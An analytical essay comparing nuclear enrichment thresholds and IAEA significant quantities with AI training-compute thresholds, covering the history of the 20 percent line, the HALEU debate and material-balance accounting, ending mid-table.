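# Enrichment Thresholds, Significant Quantities and Thresholds for AI Compute

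## Two kinds of threshold, and the argument that compares them

Governments control nuclear material partly through numerical limits. Uranium counts as highly enriched if it contains at least 20 percent uranium-235. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, uses a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material at which it cannot rule out that someone could make an explosive device. Rules for artificial intelligence now contain numerical limits too. United States export rules set limits on the performance of individual chips, and the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

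The two sets of limits look alike, and people who write about AI policy often use one to explain the other. But chips below a limit can work together, and enough of them may do what chips above the limit do. Uranium below its limit seems to behave differently. Much of the debate about where AI limits belong depends on whether this difference is real.

### Uranium

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different masses. About 99.3 percent of it is uranium-238 and about 0.7 percent is uranium-235. Only uranium-235 is fissile, meaning that it can sustain a chain reaction, in which a neutron splits a nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons that split other nuclei. Enrichment means both the share of uranium-235 in the uranium and the process of raising that share. The two isotopes react almost identically, so they are hard to separate chemically.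 Enrichment plants instead turn uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges, which separate the isotopes using their mass difference of about one percent. Most power reactors run on fuel enriched to 3 to 5 percent.

Critical mass is the smallest amount of a fissile material, in a given shape and surroundings, that sustains a chain reaction. In anything smaller, too many neutrons escape through the surface. The critical mass grows as enrichment falls, because uranium-238 absorbs neutrons without keeping the reaction going. A power reactor can run on low-enriched uranium because water or graphite in its core slows the neutrons, and slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235. A nuclear explosive depends on fast neutrons, so the fact that low-enriched uranium can fuel a reactor doesn't show whether it could make a bomb.

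### Chips, clusters and training runs

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations side by side. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the H100 made by the American company Nvidia is a common yardstick. A cluster is a set of chips on a network that lets them work on one task. During a training run, a cluster works through large amounts of text or other data and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, a little at a time. The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip or cluster performs them. For a whole run:

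total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × time in seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. The European Commission (2025) gives this formula in guidelines for developers who need to know whether the AI Act's thresholds apply to them, and works through the example of a language model that took 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s. At a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip and 50 percent utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The formula gives the same answer whether those GPU-hours come from 1,000 chips in about 15 days or 100 chips in about five months. It would also give the same answer for twice as many chips at half the speed, if utilisation stayed the same.

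Developers often use more than one type of chip. The Commission's guidelines then call for an average of the peak speeds, weighted by the number of chips of each type. Using this average in the formula is equivalent to adding up the peak speeds of the individual chips. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and sums the results.

This addition is less simple than it looks because utilisation varies. Chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and software adds delays. Typical rates for large runs are 30 to 50 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research group that tracks trends in AI. Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 38 to 43 percent on clusters of H100s, a range that *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) uses for its own cost estimates. Smaller projects can have much lower rates. *EngGPT2*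 (2026), a developer's report on its own language model, gives an average of about 21 percent with peaks of 31 percent, and about 8 percent in one stage where data processing added overhead. Two developers with the same chips and schedules can therefore differ by a factor of two or more in the FLOP they get, so a chip count is only a rough guide to compute.

Time is more flexible, within limits. Epoch AI finds that the training time of leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. It also sees economic reasons to keep runs under about nine months. A developer who reaches that point and wants more FLOP has to increase another term, for instance by adding chips.

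Developers can also estimate training FLOP without hardware data. For many large language models, the total is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or piece of a word. In the Commission's example, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens uses about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Epoch AI prefers this method when it has the necessary details, because hardware-based estimates usually involve guessing utilisation. Both methods are approximate, and the Commission accepts any estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 percent.

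The EngGPT2 developers added up the compute from every phase of their training and got 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025.

### Strength and amount

A quality threshold is a limit on a property of each unit, however many units there are, while a quantity threshold is a limit on an amount summed over units. "Quality" here means a property that a sample has throughout, like the strength of a drink, rather than how good something is.

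A rule that a shop may not sell any drink above 20 percent alcohol is a quality threshold. It bans a 25 ml measure of a 40 percent spirit but allows a 250 ml glass of 4 percent beer, although each contains 10 ml of alcohol, and it doesn't limit how many glasses of beer a customer can buy. A legal limit on the alcohol in a driver's blood is roughly a limit on the total, whichever drinks the alcohol came from. Drunkenness depends mostly on the total, so the shop's rule does little to prevent it.

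Bathwater is different because the harm depends on its temperature. Adding more lukewarm water makes a bigger bath but not a hotter one, so a limit on temperature is enough to prevent scalding. Physicists call properties like temperature intensive and properties like volume extensive. Enrichment is intensive, since two batches at 5 percent mix to make a bigger batch at 5 percent.

The 20 percent line and export limits on the speed of each chip are therefore quality thresholds. The IAEA's significant quantity, in kilograms, and the AI Act's 10^25 FLOP are quantity thresholds. Limits on clusters are harder to classify. A cluster's speed is the sum of its chips' speeds, so a cap on it is a quantity threshold for chips. But speed is also a property of each cluster, and somebody can own five clusters just below the cap, like the customer with five glasses of beer, because the cap applies to each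 cluster separately.

### The nuclear comparison in AI policy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on the nuclear domain for lessons about AI. They fall into four areas: the early governance of a new technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Hatz judges nuclear models to be dominant in proposals about global catastrophic risk and international security, while the AI Act takes more from product-safety law. The count of 43 doesn't show what share of all writing on AI governance uses the comparison. It probably understates how often the comparison comes up, since Hatz left out works that discuss it without engaging properly with a nuclear case or theory.

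Hatz mainly finds that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ a lot. It supplies a vocabulary for strategic competition and warnings from failed plans, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. That is a fair defence of the literature as a whole, but it doesn't extend easily to thresholds, because borrowing a type of limit only makes sense if the reason for it applies to both technologies.

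Several of the works treat chips as the counterpart of fissile material. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) makes the comparison in more detail. It argues that uranium and compute both require large investments, lead to products with safe and harmful uses, and have "quantitative measures of quality", such as the level of enrichment or a chip's operations per watt. A footnote adds that a chip is closer to a centrifuge than to uranium, because it is where the processing happens. The paper's diagram, "AI Training is Similar to Uranium Enrichment", reappears in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new international institutions. *Hardware-Level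 Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still describes the nuclear regime as a widely invoked reference point.

The critics mostly accept that both technologies need scarce physical inputs. Klyman and Piliero (2024) make that point themselves in *AI and the A-bomb*, but argue that the important similarities end there. On their account, civil and military nuclear work are clearly separate because a power programme doesn't need bomb-grade uranium. They see no such separation in AI, where a system that helps a chemist find a drug could help someone else make a nerve agent. The argument about thresholds is distinct from this objection about uses. It concerns amounts, and would be a problem for limits on chips even if everyone agreed on which uses were dangerous.

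### The argument in five premises

1. Below some level of enrichment, no amount of uranium makes a bomb.
2. The legal line marks that boundary.
3. The quantity of uranium matters only above the line.
4. The capability of an AI system depends on total compute, which is a sum over chips.
5. So a limit on each chip sets no limit on anybody's total, and the limit must sit on clusters or totals.

In the everyday cases, uranium is like bathwater and compute is like alcohol. The premises are quite different kinds of claim, so each needs its own test.

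The claim that no amount of weakly enriched uranium makes a bomb is a matter of physics. It applies only to the material as it stands, and an owner with centrifuges can enrich it further. The claim that the legal line marks the physical boundary is about law and its history, since lawmakers may have put the line at the boundary or somewhere convenient nearby. The third claim, that quantity matters only above the line, can be tested by looking at how inspectors treat material below it. If they weigh it and keep accounts of it, they evidently think its quantity matters.

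The premise about AI has two parts. The first is that more compute brings more capability. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* starts from this, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95 percent between the compute used to train a model and its performance on standard benchmarks. They compare compute to the quantity of fissile material, which influences a weapon's yield. The correlation is strong evidence that compute and performance rise together, but developers were also improving their methods and data over the same years, and a correlation across models can't separate the effects of those improvements from the effect of compute.

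The other part is that compute can be added up across chips of any kind. ChinaTalk's newsletter essay *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* disputes this. It compares two hypothetical countries with the same total compute. One has about 1.55 million chips, including 600,000 H100s and H800s for large-scale training and serious inference. The other has perhaps 50,000 frontier chips scattered over several clusters, around 450,000 middling chips with slower connections and memory, and close to 6.5 million others. The formula for total FLOP can reflect such differences only through lower utilisation, and engineers would have to work out how much lower.

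The last premise also relies on the unstated assumption that a person who wants more chips can get them. A cap on each glass of beer does limit the total if the customer can afford only two glasses. Money, electricity and the supply of chips might limit total compute in the same way.

The conclusion about chips doesn't depend on the nuclear premises. If compute adds up over chips, and chips are available in any number, then a limit on each chip doesn't limit the total. The nuclear premises explain why a limit on each unit could work for uranium but fail for chips. If they were false, this contrast would weaken, but the advice about clusters and totals would still stand. That advice does depend on the premise that the compute of weak chips adds up.

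## The 20 percent enrichment line

The first premise, that below some level of enrichment no amount of uranium makes a bomb, is true, and that level is about 6 percent. The second premise, that the legal line marks this level, is false, because the line is at 20 percent. The officials who proposed it in 1954 already thought that somebody with enough uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent could make a weapon.

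### Why critical mass climbs as enrichment falls

A chain reaction in uranium metal continues if each neutron leads, on average, to at least one more. Some neutrons escape through the surface, and a larger lump loses a smaller share of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a block so large that none escape, every 100 neutrons lead to 110 in the next generation. A smaller lump of the same metal can then lose about 9 percent of its neutrons and still keep the reaction going. If some of the uranium-235 is replaced with uranium-238, so that 100 neutrons lead to only 101, the lump can lose only about 1 percent. It therefore has to be much larger, and doubling its width multiplies its mass by eight. With slightly more uranium-238, 100 neutrons lead to only 99, and the reaction dies out in a lump of any size.

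Critical mass rises faster and faster as enrichment falls. Below about 6 percent, uranium metal has no critical mass at all without water or graphite to slow the neutrons. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) give this figure in *Science*. Cosgrove and Read (2024) also give it in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, although they reject much of the rest of the *Science* article.

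Fuel for ordinary power reactors, at 3 to 5 percent enrichment, is below this floor. Even thousands of tonnes of it could not sustain a fast chain reaction unless the owner enriched it further.

Kemp and colleagues judge that just above the minimum enrichment for a critical mass, a weapon would need a prohibitively large amount of uranium. That amount shrinks as enrichment rises, with no sudden drop at 20 percent. They estimate that several hundred to about 1,000 kg would be enough at 19.75 percent, the level most designers of new reactors favour. The upper amount contains about 198 kg of uranium-235, compared with the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The ratio is only a rough guide to how much more uranium-235 a weapon needs at lower enrichment, because the first figure is an estimate for a weapon and the second is used by inspectors.

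Physics therefore sets one sharp boundary, at about 6 percent enrichment. Above that, the critical mass falls smoothly as enrichment rises, so setting a higher line requires a judgment about how much mass and difficulty make a weapon impractical.

### A ceiling and a cap

In the 1950s the United States began to export research reactors under President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. Research reactors produce neutrons for experiments and for making radioactive isotopes. Higher enrichment allows a smaller core and a more intense supply of neutrons, so the United States had reason to choose the highest enrichment that wouldn't help other countries build a bomb.

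The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the US agency then in charge of nuclear technology, had to decide how high that was. In 1954 Lawrence Hafstad, its director of reactor development, wrote that, according to information from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, uranium enriched to 10 percent was "not suitable for any practical weapon". At higher concentrations, the United States could prevent a weapon by restricting the total amount it supplied. *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* includes Hafstad's advice. The article is by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an expert group that von Hippel, one of the *Science* authors, co-founded.

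He recommended exporting no fuel above 20 percent. Uranium between 10 and 20 percent would count as insignificant for weapons only if a country's total holding stayed within a formula:

maximum kilograms of uranium = 2 ÷ C^1.7

C is the enrichment written as a fraction. At 10 percent (C = 0.1) the formula gives 100 kg, and at 20 percent it gives 31 kg.

Because of the exponent in Hafstad's formula, doubling the enrichment from 10 to 20 percent cuts the cap from 100 kg to 31 kg. If only the amount of uranium-235 mattered, the cap would be 50 kg. The permitted uranium-235 falls from 10 kg to about 6 kg, which fits the physics, since more highly enriched material has proportionally less uranium-238 interfering with the chain reaction.

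The 20 percent line thus began as half of a rule. Hafstad combined this quality threshold with a quantity threshold, a cap that applied to everything a country held. A country with five small research reactors would have had to count the fuel in all of them toward the cap.

Kemp and colleagues report that the AEC allowed exports of uranium enriched up to 20 percent partly because it worried that reactors using less enriched fuel would cost more. So although the line came out of a technical study, it was a compromise between the risk of weapons and the cost of reactors.

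### How the cap disappeared

The first exports under Atoms for Peace followed Hafstad's formula. The United States later dropped the limit on quantity but kept the 20 percent figure, at least formally. In the mid-1960s the AEC organised a new study of how domestic companies should account for and guard nuclear material. The resulting security rules exempted any quantity of uranium enriched below 20 percent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the regulation of civil nuclear material, adopted 20 percent as the lower limit of weapons-usable uranium in its 1979 rule on physical protection. The IAEA similarly classes uranium below 20 percent as "indirect use material", meaning it needs further enrichment before it can be used in a weapon.

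Kemp and colleagues say they can't tell why regulators set aside the earlier Los Alamos finding, because the details are still classified, but they suggest some reasons. Few reactors used uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent, and a single research reactor held too little for a weapon. Regulators thought it implausible that thieves would strike several reactors at once. An advisory panel of industry representatives also expected future reactors to use plutonium, which is a much more attractive bomb material. These guesses are plausible, though Kemp and colleagues want the rule changed. Still, the guesses about research reactors and simultaneous thefts concern how much material people held in one place, which is not a question of physics.

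Governments didn't always keep to the 20 percent line. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union used research reactors to win allies. The International Panel on Fissile Materials counts about forty countries without nuclear weapons that received reactors fuelled with uranium enriched above 90 percent. The United States revived the 20 percent limit for new exports after India's first nuclear test in 1974. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States and Russia worked together to convert the reactors they had exported to fuel enriched to 19.75 percent.

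That conversion removed a large amount of much more dangerous material, which is a good argument for having some kind of line at 20 percent. It also left a lot of reactor fuel just under the line. Kemp and colleagues think generations of nuclear professionals came to read the line as the technical boundary between usable and unusable uranium. That reading is the second premise, and it leaves out Hafstad's condition.

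### The case for a lower line

Uranium enriched to between 10 and just under 20 percent is called high-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU. Until recently people used little of it. Many new reactor designs need it because they are small and lose many neutrons, or because they use fast neutrons and need more concentrated fuel. Kemp and colleagues note that many designs require hundreds to thousands of kilograms of HALEU, so one reactor might hold enough for a weapon.

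Governments are helping to fund this shift. In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's lobbying organisation, asked the government to supply more than a hundred tonnes of HALEU a year by the late 2020s. The Department of Energy later offered up to $4 billion towards two demonstration reactors that would each use several tonnes, and Congress provided $2.72 billion to subsidise the production of low-enriched uranium, including HALEU. Britain has also announced subsidies.

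The central claim of the *Science* article is that uranium enriched above about 12 percent could make a practical weapon. The article uses a simple wartime formula for explosive yield, with inputs from published sources. At 19.75 percent enrichment, it estimates yields similar to or greater than that of the Hiroshima bomb. It also cites J. Carson Mark, a former head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos, who told Congress in 1984 that uranium enriched to as little as 10 percent was usable in a weapon.

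They wanted Congress to have the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons and for preventing their spread, commission a new study by weapons-laboratory experts. Independent reviewers with security clearances would then check it. They expected the study to result in a lower enrichment threshold for weapons-usable uranium. They suggested keeping power-reactor fuel below 10 to 12 percent, or else guarding large amounts of HALEU enriched beyond that as strictly as highly enriched uranium.

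### The replies

The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body with more than 10,000 members, responded in an open letter to the editor of *Science*. It argued that a finite critical mass doesn't make a material usable in a weapon, because building a working device from HALEU would be very complex, and impossible with certain fuels. It added that research reactors around the world had used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence that anyone had tried to divert it. The society also opposed any unilateral US change to the current definitions, since they were agreed internationally through the IAEA.

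The objection about critical mass is correct in general, but Kemp and colleagues didn't treat every finite critical mass as usable. They put the minimum enrichment for a chain reaction at about 6 percent and the practical limit at about 12 percent, and the difference is their allowance for impracticality. The society's point about fuel types is stronger. Extracting uranium from finished fuel and converting it to a usable form takes work, and how much depends on the fuel.

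The safety record is evidence about inspections, but it comes mostly from research reactors, each with a small amount of material, while the worry is about power reactors with hundreds or thousands of kilograms. The society fairly criticized the article's claim that countries with HALEU would be "only days away from a bomb", since Kemp and colleagues offered no calculation of how long the work would take.

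Cosgrove and Read argued that the yield formula came from work on much more concentrated material, and that its simplifications probably fail for HALEU because the chain reaction grows far more slowly there. They also noted that the formula would predict a substantial explosion even from uranium enriched to 6 percent, which Kemp and colleagues themselves consider impractical. The formula therefore can't be relied on to find the practical limit.

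That is a serious objection to the 12 percent figure and the predicted yields. It matters less for the broader claim that enough HALEU could make a weapon, because the 1954 advice and Mark's testimony don't depend on the article's use of the formula.

Mark's testimony was more mixed than the *Science* article suggests. Cosgrove and Read quote him as saying that it was "possible on paper to imagine" an explosion at enrichments down to 10 percent, but also that the penalties were "quite tremendous". He told Congress that highly enriched uranium was a range of different materials, and warned against "blind black and white categorisation". He supported considering 50 percent fuel for research reactors, when the proposal before the hearing was 20 percent. He seems to have thought that the danger rises gradually with enrichment, which does not fit well with a line at either 12 or 20 percent.

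Cosgrove and Read think that judging the difficulty is nearly impossible without classified information, so they support a new study. But they reject the assumption that it should end in a lower limit. They add that governments already accept risks from plutonium from ordinary reactor fuel, although the United States has shown that such plutonium can work in a weapon.

### What a lower line would cost

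Kemp and colleagues wrote that many reactor designs could go ahead under an enrichment limit of 10 to 12 percent "with only modest economic consequences". Cosgrove and Read traced this claim to the proceedings of a workshop on microreactors, very small reactors that typically produce 1 to 10 megawatts of electricity. An analysis there had found that fuel enriched to below roughly 10 percent made economic sense for microreactors, but this finding doesn't apply to the other designs.

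A lower limit would be a serious problem for some of those designs. One popular type of fuel, made of tiny coated particles that tolerate very high temperatures, loses more neutrons to uranium-238 than ordinary fuel does. Cosgrove and Read therefore expect that larger reactors using it could run on uranium enriched to less than 10 percent, but that smaller ones would become unviable. Fast reactors, which do not slow their neutrons down, need more than 12 percent enrichment if they use uranium fuel. If the limit were below that, they would have to use plutonium or not run.

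Switching to plutonium fuel might not make the world any safer. Less enriched uranium fuel also produces more plutonium as the reactor runs, because it contains more uranium-238, some of which turns into plutonium. An enrichment limit can therefore be too low as well as too high, even if its only purpose is to prevent the spread of weapons.

This cost argument is against lowering the enrichment limit. It mostly doesn't apply to the other proposal, stricter protection for large amounts of HALEU, because guards and fences also cost money but don't stop a reactor from working.

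### From the line to the guards

On January 2, 2025, Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, responded to the article in a letter to *Science*, which the NNSA (2025) also published. She named reactor type, enrichment, quantity and form of fuel as important factors in judging the risk. She said her agency had regularly evaluated HALEU in largely classified reports and was "finalizing plans" to commission a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. IPFM expected the study to go forward but wasn't sure Hruby's successor in the incoming administration would be as open to the question.

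Hruby treated quantity as a factor in the risk from fuel enriched to less than 20 percent, though she didn't endorse the 12 percent figure. A regulator would have no reason to consider quantity if no amount of fuel below 20 percent could pose a risk.

Security rules sort nuclear material into categories by type and amount. Guards must prevent theft of Category I material, the most strictly protected, while for Category II the aim is to detect a theft early. Edwin Lyman, one of the *Science* authors, points out in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (2025) that HALEU never reaches Category I under US or international rules, however much of it a site holds. He proposes that amounts containing about 20 kg or more of uranium-235 should get similar protection to Category I material.

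That is about 100 kg of uranium at 19.75 percent, or 200 kg at 10 percent. Hafstad's cap for a whole country was 31 kg at 20 percent and 100 kg at 10 percent, so Lyman's threshold is two to three times as high. Hafstad wanted to limit what a country could own, while Lyman wants to decide when a site needs its strictest guards. Lyman bases his number on published information and computer codes, and he acknowledges that US national laboratories have described the direct use of HALEU in weapons as impractical, though not impossible. His proposal would leave the 20 percent line in place and add a quantity threshold below it.

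US regulators have since moved part of the way. In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) proposed a large revision of its security rules. Most of it is meant to cut costs, and the agency expects net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years. For Category II material, though, the proposal would require "prompt" detection of theft instead of the current "early" detection. Sites would also have to store the material in a controlled-access area and have measures to delay bulk theft.

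The NRC's explanation supports the idea that officials had not planned for much HALEU. The agency's Category II requirements date from 1979. After the 2001 attacks, it ordered extra security at fuel facilities holding Category I and Category III material. The only sites then licensed for Category II amounts were research and other non-power reactors, which the NRC dealt with through individual letters, and it never wrote extra measures specific to Category II.

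The change would be fairly narrow. HALEU would stay in Category II regardless of the amount. The NRC says sites already licensed for such material could keep their existing plans, so the new requirements would fall mainly on new applicants. Fuel inside the protected area of a power reactor would come under the reactor's own security rules. Even so, the Union of Concerned Scientists, the advocacy group where Lyman directs work on nuclear power safety, calls the HALEU provision a "bright spot" in a plan it otherwise condemns, in its press release *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026).

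The comment period closed on July 27, 2026. In late October the NRC finalised a different rule, on the evidence companies can use in reactor licence applications. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (Hale, 2026) describes that rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the same presidential order, which suggests that the security proposal was still pending.

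Meanwhile, HALEU is spreading. The US government made a third round of HALEU allocations in July 2026, for a NASA mission to Mars and a microreactor for the Air Force, according to World Nuclear News' *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations* (2026). In September the reactor developer Antares signed a HALEU supply contract with the enrichment company Centrus. Deliveries are due to start by the end of the decade, according to World Nuclear News' *Antares, Centrus sign multi-year HALEU contract* (2026).

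### Where quantity stops mattering

Nobody in this dispute questions the floor at about 6 percent. The first premise is literally true below that level, which includes ordinary power-reactor fuel. Between 6 percent and 10 or 12 percent, the premise holds in a weaker form. A large enough lump would sustain a chain reaction, but according to both the 1954 advice and the *Science* article, it wouldn't make a practical weapon.

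The premise has no good support from there up to 20 percent. A HALEU weapon may well be very hard to make, as the critics argue, but the difficulty falls gradually as enrichment rises, and uranium at 19.75 percent is almost the same material as uranium at 20 percent. The second premise therefore fails even if Cosgrove and Read are right about the formula. The legal line would mark the physical boundary only if quantity stopped mattering just below 20 percent, and neither they nor the American Nuclear Society claim that it does.

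The 20 percent line may still have been a sensible rule for decades. Most owners of HALEU had only small amounts, so a limit on enrichment was enough without a limit on total quantity. Hafstad had made the condition of small amounts explicit with his cap. Reactors that hold tonnes of HALEU no longer meet that condition, but the line is still at 20 percent.

Between the 6 percent floor and 20 percent, a large enough quantity of uranium can make up for low enrichment, so a limit on enrichment is safe only while something else keeps the total small. The strict contrast with chips therefore holds only at the 6 percent floor. A limit on each chip would resemble that floor if no number of chips below the limit could do the work that worries the regulator. If enough of them could, the limit would be closer to the 20 percent line without Hafstad's cap.

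## The significant quantity and how nuclear material is added up

The third premise, that the quantity of uranium matters only above the line, doesn't fit how inspectors treat uranium. They keep accounts of it at every enrichment, including natural uranium, and they have set a size of loss that inspections should detect at low enrichment as well as high. Enrichment changes how much each kilogram counts.

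### What the significant quantity measures

The IAEA (2022) gives the current values of the significant quantity (SQ), its rough measure of how much material might be enough for a bomb, in its *Safeguards Glossary*. Safeguards are the accounts, inspections, seals and cameras that the agency uses to check that civil material stays in civil use. The SQ depends on the material:

| Material | One SQ |
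|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes |
| Depleted uranium, left over from enrichment | 20 tonnes |

The figures for enriched uranium refer to the uranium-235 it contains, so the total weight of uranium in one SQ depends on the enrichment. It is about 28 kg at 90 percent enrichment, 125 kg at 20 percent and 1,500 kg at 5 percent. Ten tonnes of natural uranium contain about 70 kg of uranium-235, close to the 75 kg SQ for low-enriched uranium.

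The International Atomic Energy Agency sets a significant quantity for low-enriched uranium because a country could enrich it further, even though uranium enriched to 5 percent can't produce a nuclear explosion.

At each plant, inspectors aim to check enough to conclude that nobody has removed one SQ or more since the last full inventory. They also aim to detect a sudden removal within a target time. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) lists these targets: one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that have not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in used fuel, and a year for uranium below 20 percent. The targets follow the agency's estimates of how long a country would need to turn each material into weapon parts, which range from 7–10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal to 3–12 months for low-enriched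 uranium.

People often misread the SQ as the smallest amount that makes a bomb. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, describe it as an estimated minimum, which Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, calls incorrect. The glossary warns against confusing the SQ with a critical mass, since the SQ includes an allowance for material lost in processing. Under one common set of assumptions, a critical mass of uranium enriched to 90 percent contains about 25 kg of uranium-235, the same amount as the SQ. But Dalnoki-Veress, Lewis and Pomper (2012), in *Significant Quantities Rant*, call this a coincidence and say the SQ figure came from a panel of experts.

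A country can lawfully own thousands of SQs if it declares them, but it may not divert (secretly move out of civil use) even a fraction of one, so the SQ isn't a legal allowance either. Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty sign agreements modelled on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153. These agreements apply safeguards to all nuclear material in peaceful use in the country, starting when uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. The 20 percent line doesn't affect which material is counted.

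### Closing a material balance

Kuperman and colleagues compare the agency's main method, material balance accounting, to an audit. It begins by dividing each plant into material balance areas, zones where staff can measure everything that enters and leaves. The operator records each transfer. At intervals, usually once a year, staff also measure everything that is physically there. They then work out the material unaccounted for (MUF):

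MUF = opening inventory + additions − removals − closing inventory

Inspectors check the operator's figures by examining records, weighing containers and sending samples to laboratories. At most reactors the MUF should be zero, because the fuel comes in assemblies that people can count. Any other result means something is wrong, perhaps just a bookkeeping mistake. At plants that handle powder, liquid or gas, the accounts rarely balance exactly, because every measurement has some error and material sticks to pipes and filters.

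In an invented example, a plant makes reactor fuel from uranium enriched to 4 percent. It starts the year with 20,000 kg of uranium, receives 100,000 kg, ships 95,000 kg and finds 24,800 kg at the end. According to its records it should have 25,000 kg, so the MUF is 200 kg, which contains 8 kg of uranium-235. The glossary gives an expected measurement error of 0.3 percent for this type of plant, stated as a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely errors spread. That is 300 kg on a throughput of 100,000 kg, so a gap of 200 kg is unremarkable. Losing one SQ would stand out, because at this enrichment it is 1,875 kg of uranium, more than six standard deviations.

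If the plant is ten times bigger, the standard deviation grows to 3,000 kg while the SQ stays at 1,875 kg. An inspector who wants at most 5 percent false alarms can raise the alarm only when the MUF exceeds about 1.65 standard deviations. For the MUF to exceed that threshold 95 percent of the time, the true loss has to be about 3.3 standard deviations. In the bigger plant, that is nearly 10,000 kg of uranium, or more than five SQs.

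The problem is worse for plants that extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, where the expected error is 1 percent and the SQ is only 8 kg. According to Kuperman and colleagues, the smallest loss that accounting could be expected to detect at a plant processing 800 tonnes of used fuel a year is 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 SQs. The IAEA's expert advisers had recommended a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting the loss of one SQ, with a false-alarm rate under 5 percent. The agency acknowledged that it couldn't meet this, and adopted a looser goal based on what measurements could detect at the time.

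More frequent accounting would help, because less material passes through the plant between balances. In 1990 Marvin Miller, an MIT researcher, calculated that weekly inventories could reveal the sudden loss of one SQ of plutonium. Kuperman and colleagues reply that a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so operators would have to estimate the material inside running equipment. The 246 kg figure describes accounting alone, and inspectors also use seals and cameras, though these can't cover every pipe, valve and tank.

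### Adding up over time and across places

Someone trying to avoid notice might take a little material at a time. The glossary calls this protracted diversion when the removals add up to an SQ between one physical inventory and the next. The MUF covers that whole period, so many small thefts show up in it as readily as one large theft of the same total.

To detect losses that continue over several periods, inspectors can add the MUFs of those periods. One year's closing inventory is the next year's opening inventory, so every inventory except the first and last cancels out, along with the errors in measuring it. Random errors in the recorded transfers also partly cancel, while the total from a steady loss keeps growing.

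In the smaller fuel plant, a loss of 300 kg of uranium a year would look like ordinary error in any single year. After ten years, the loss would total 3,000 kg. If the yearly errors were independent, their combined standard deviation would grow only with the square root of the number of years, to about 950 kg, and the loss would be visible. A scale that always reads slightly low would invalidate this calculation, because its errors also add up from year to year. MUF can also grow for an innocent reason. Kuperman and colleagues point out that residue can accumulate in equipment for years, and that operators may have to dismantle and clean the equipment to find out whether residue explains the MUF.

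Adding up material across sites takes more organisation. The IAEA keeps one inventory of all the safeguarded material in a country. Under the model agreement, it may combine material balance areas at separate sites into one, and a country can have a catch-all area covering many small users, such as laboratories. The agency also checks the shipments one site reports against the receipts another reports. The glossary lists borrowing material from another plant during an inspection as a way to conceal a loss, and comparing several sites' records could expose this.

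The traditional inspection goal applied to each plant separately, so it didn't directly address a country that took half an SQ from each of two plants. Since the early 2000s the agency has planned its work for the country as a whole. Its analysts trace the routes by which a country could acquire one SQ, including routes that combine declared plants with secret ones. Kuperman and colleagues worry that this approach has come with lighter checks at some declared plants and relies on great confidence that the agency can find secret plants.

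### Effective kilograms

To decide how much inspection a site needs, the agency has to compare a tonne of reactor fuel with a few kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Adding up the uranium would exaggerate the importance of the fuel. The model agreement uses a unit called the effective kilogram. For plutonium it is simply the weight. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more:

effective kilograms = kilograms of uranium × enrichment²

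Enrichment is a fraction here, so 1,000 kg at 5 percent counts as 1,000 × 0.05², or 2.5 effective kilograms. Natural uranium has a fixed weighting of 0.0001. The SQ weights uranium differently, as the contents of one tonne show:

| Enrichment of one tonne | Uranium-235 | SQs | Effective kilograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 percent (natural) | 7 kg | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 percent | 50 kg | 0.7 | 2.5 |
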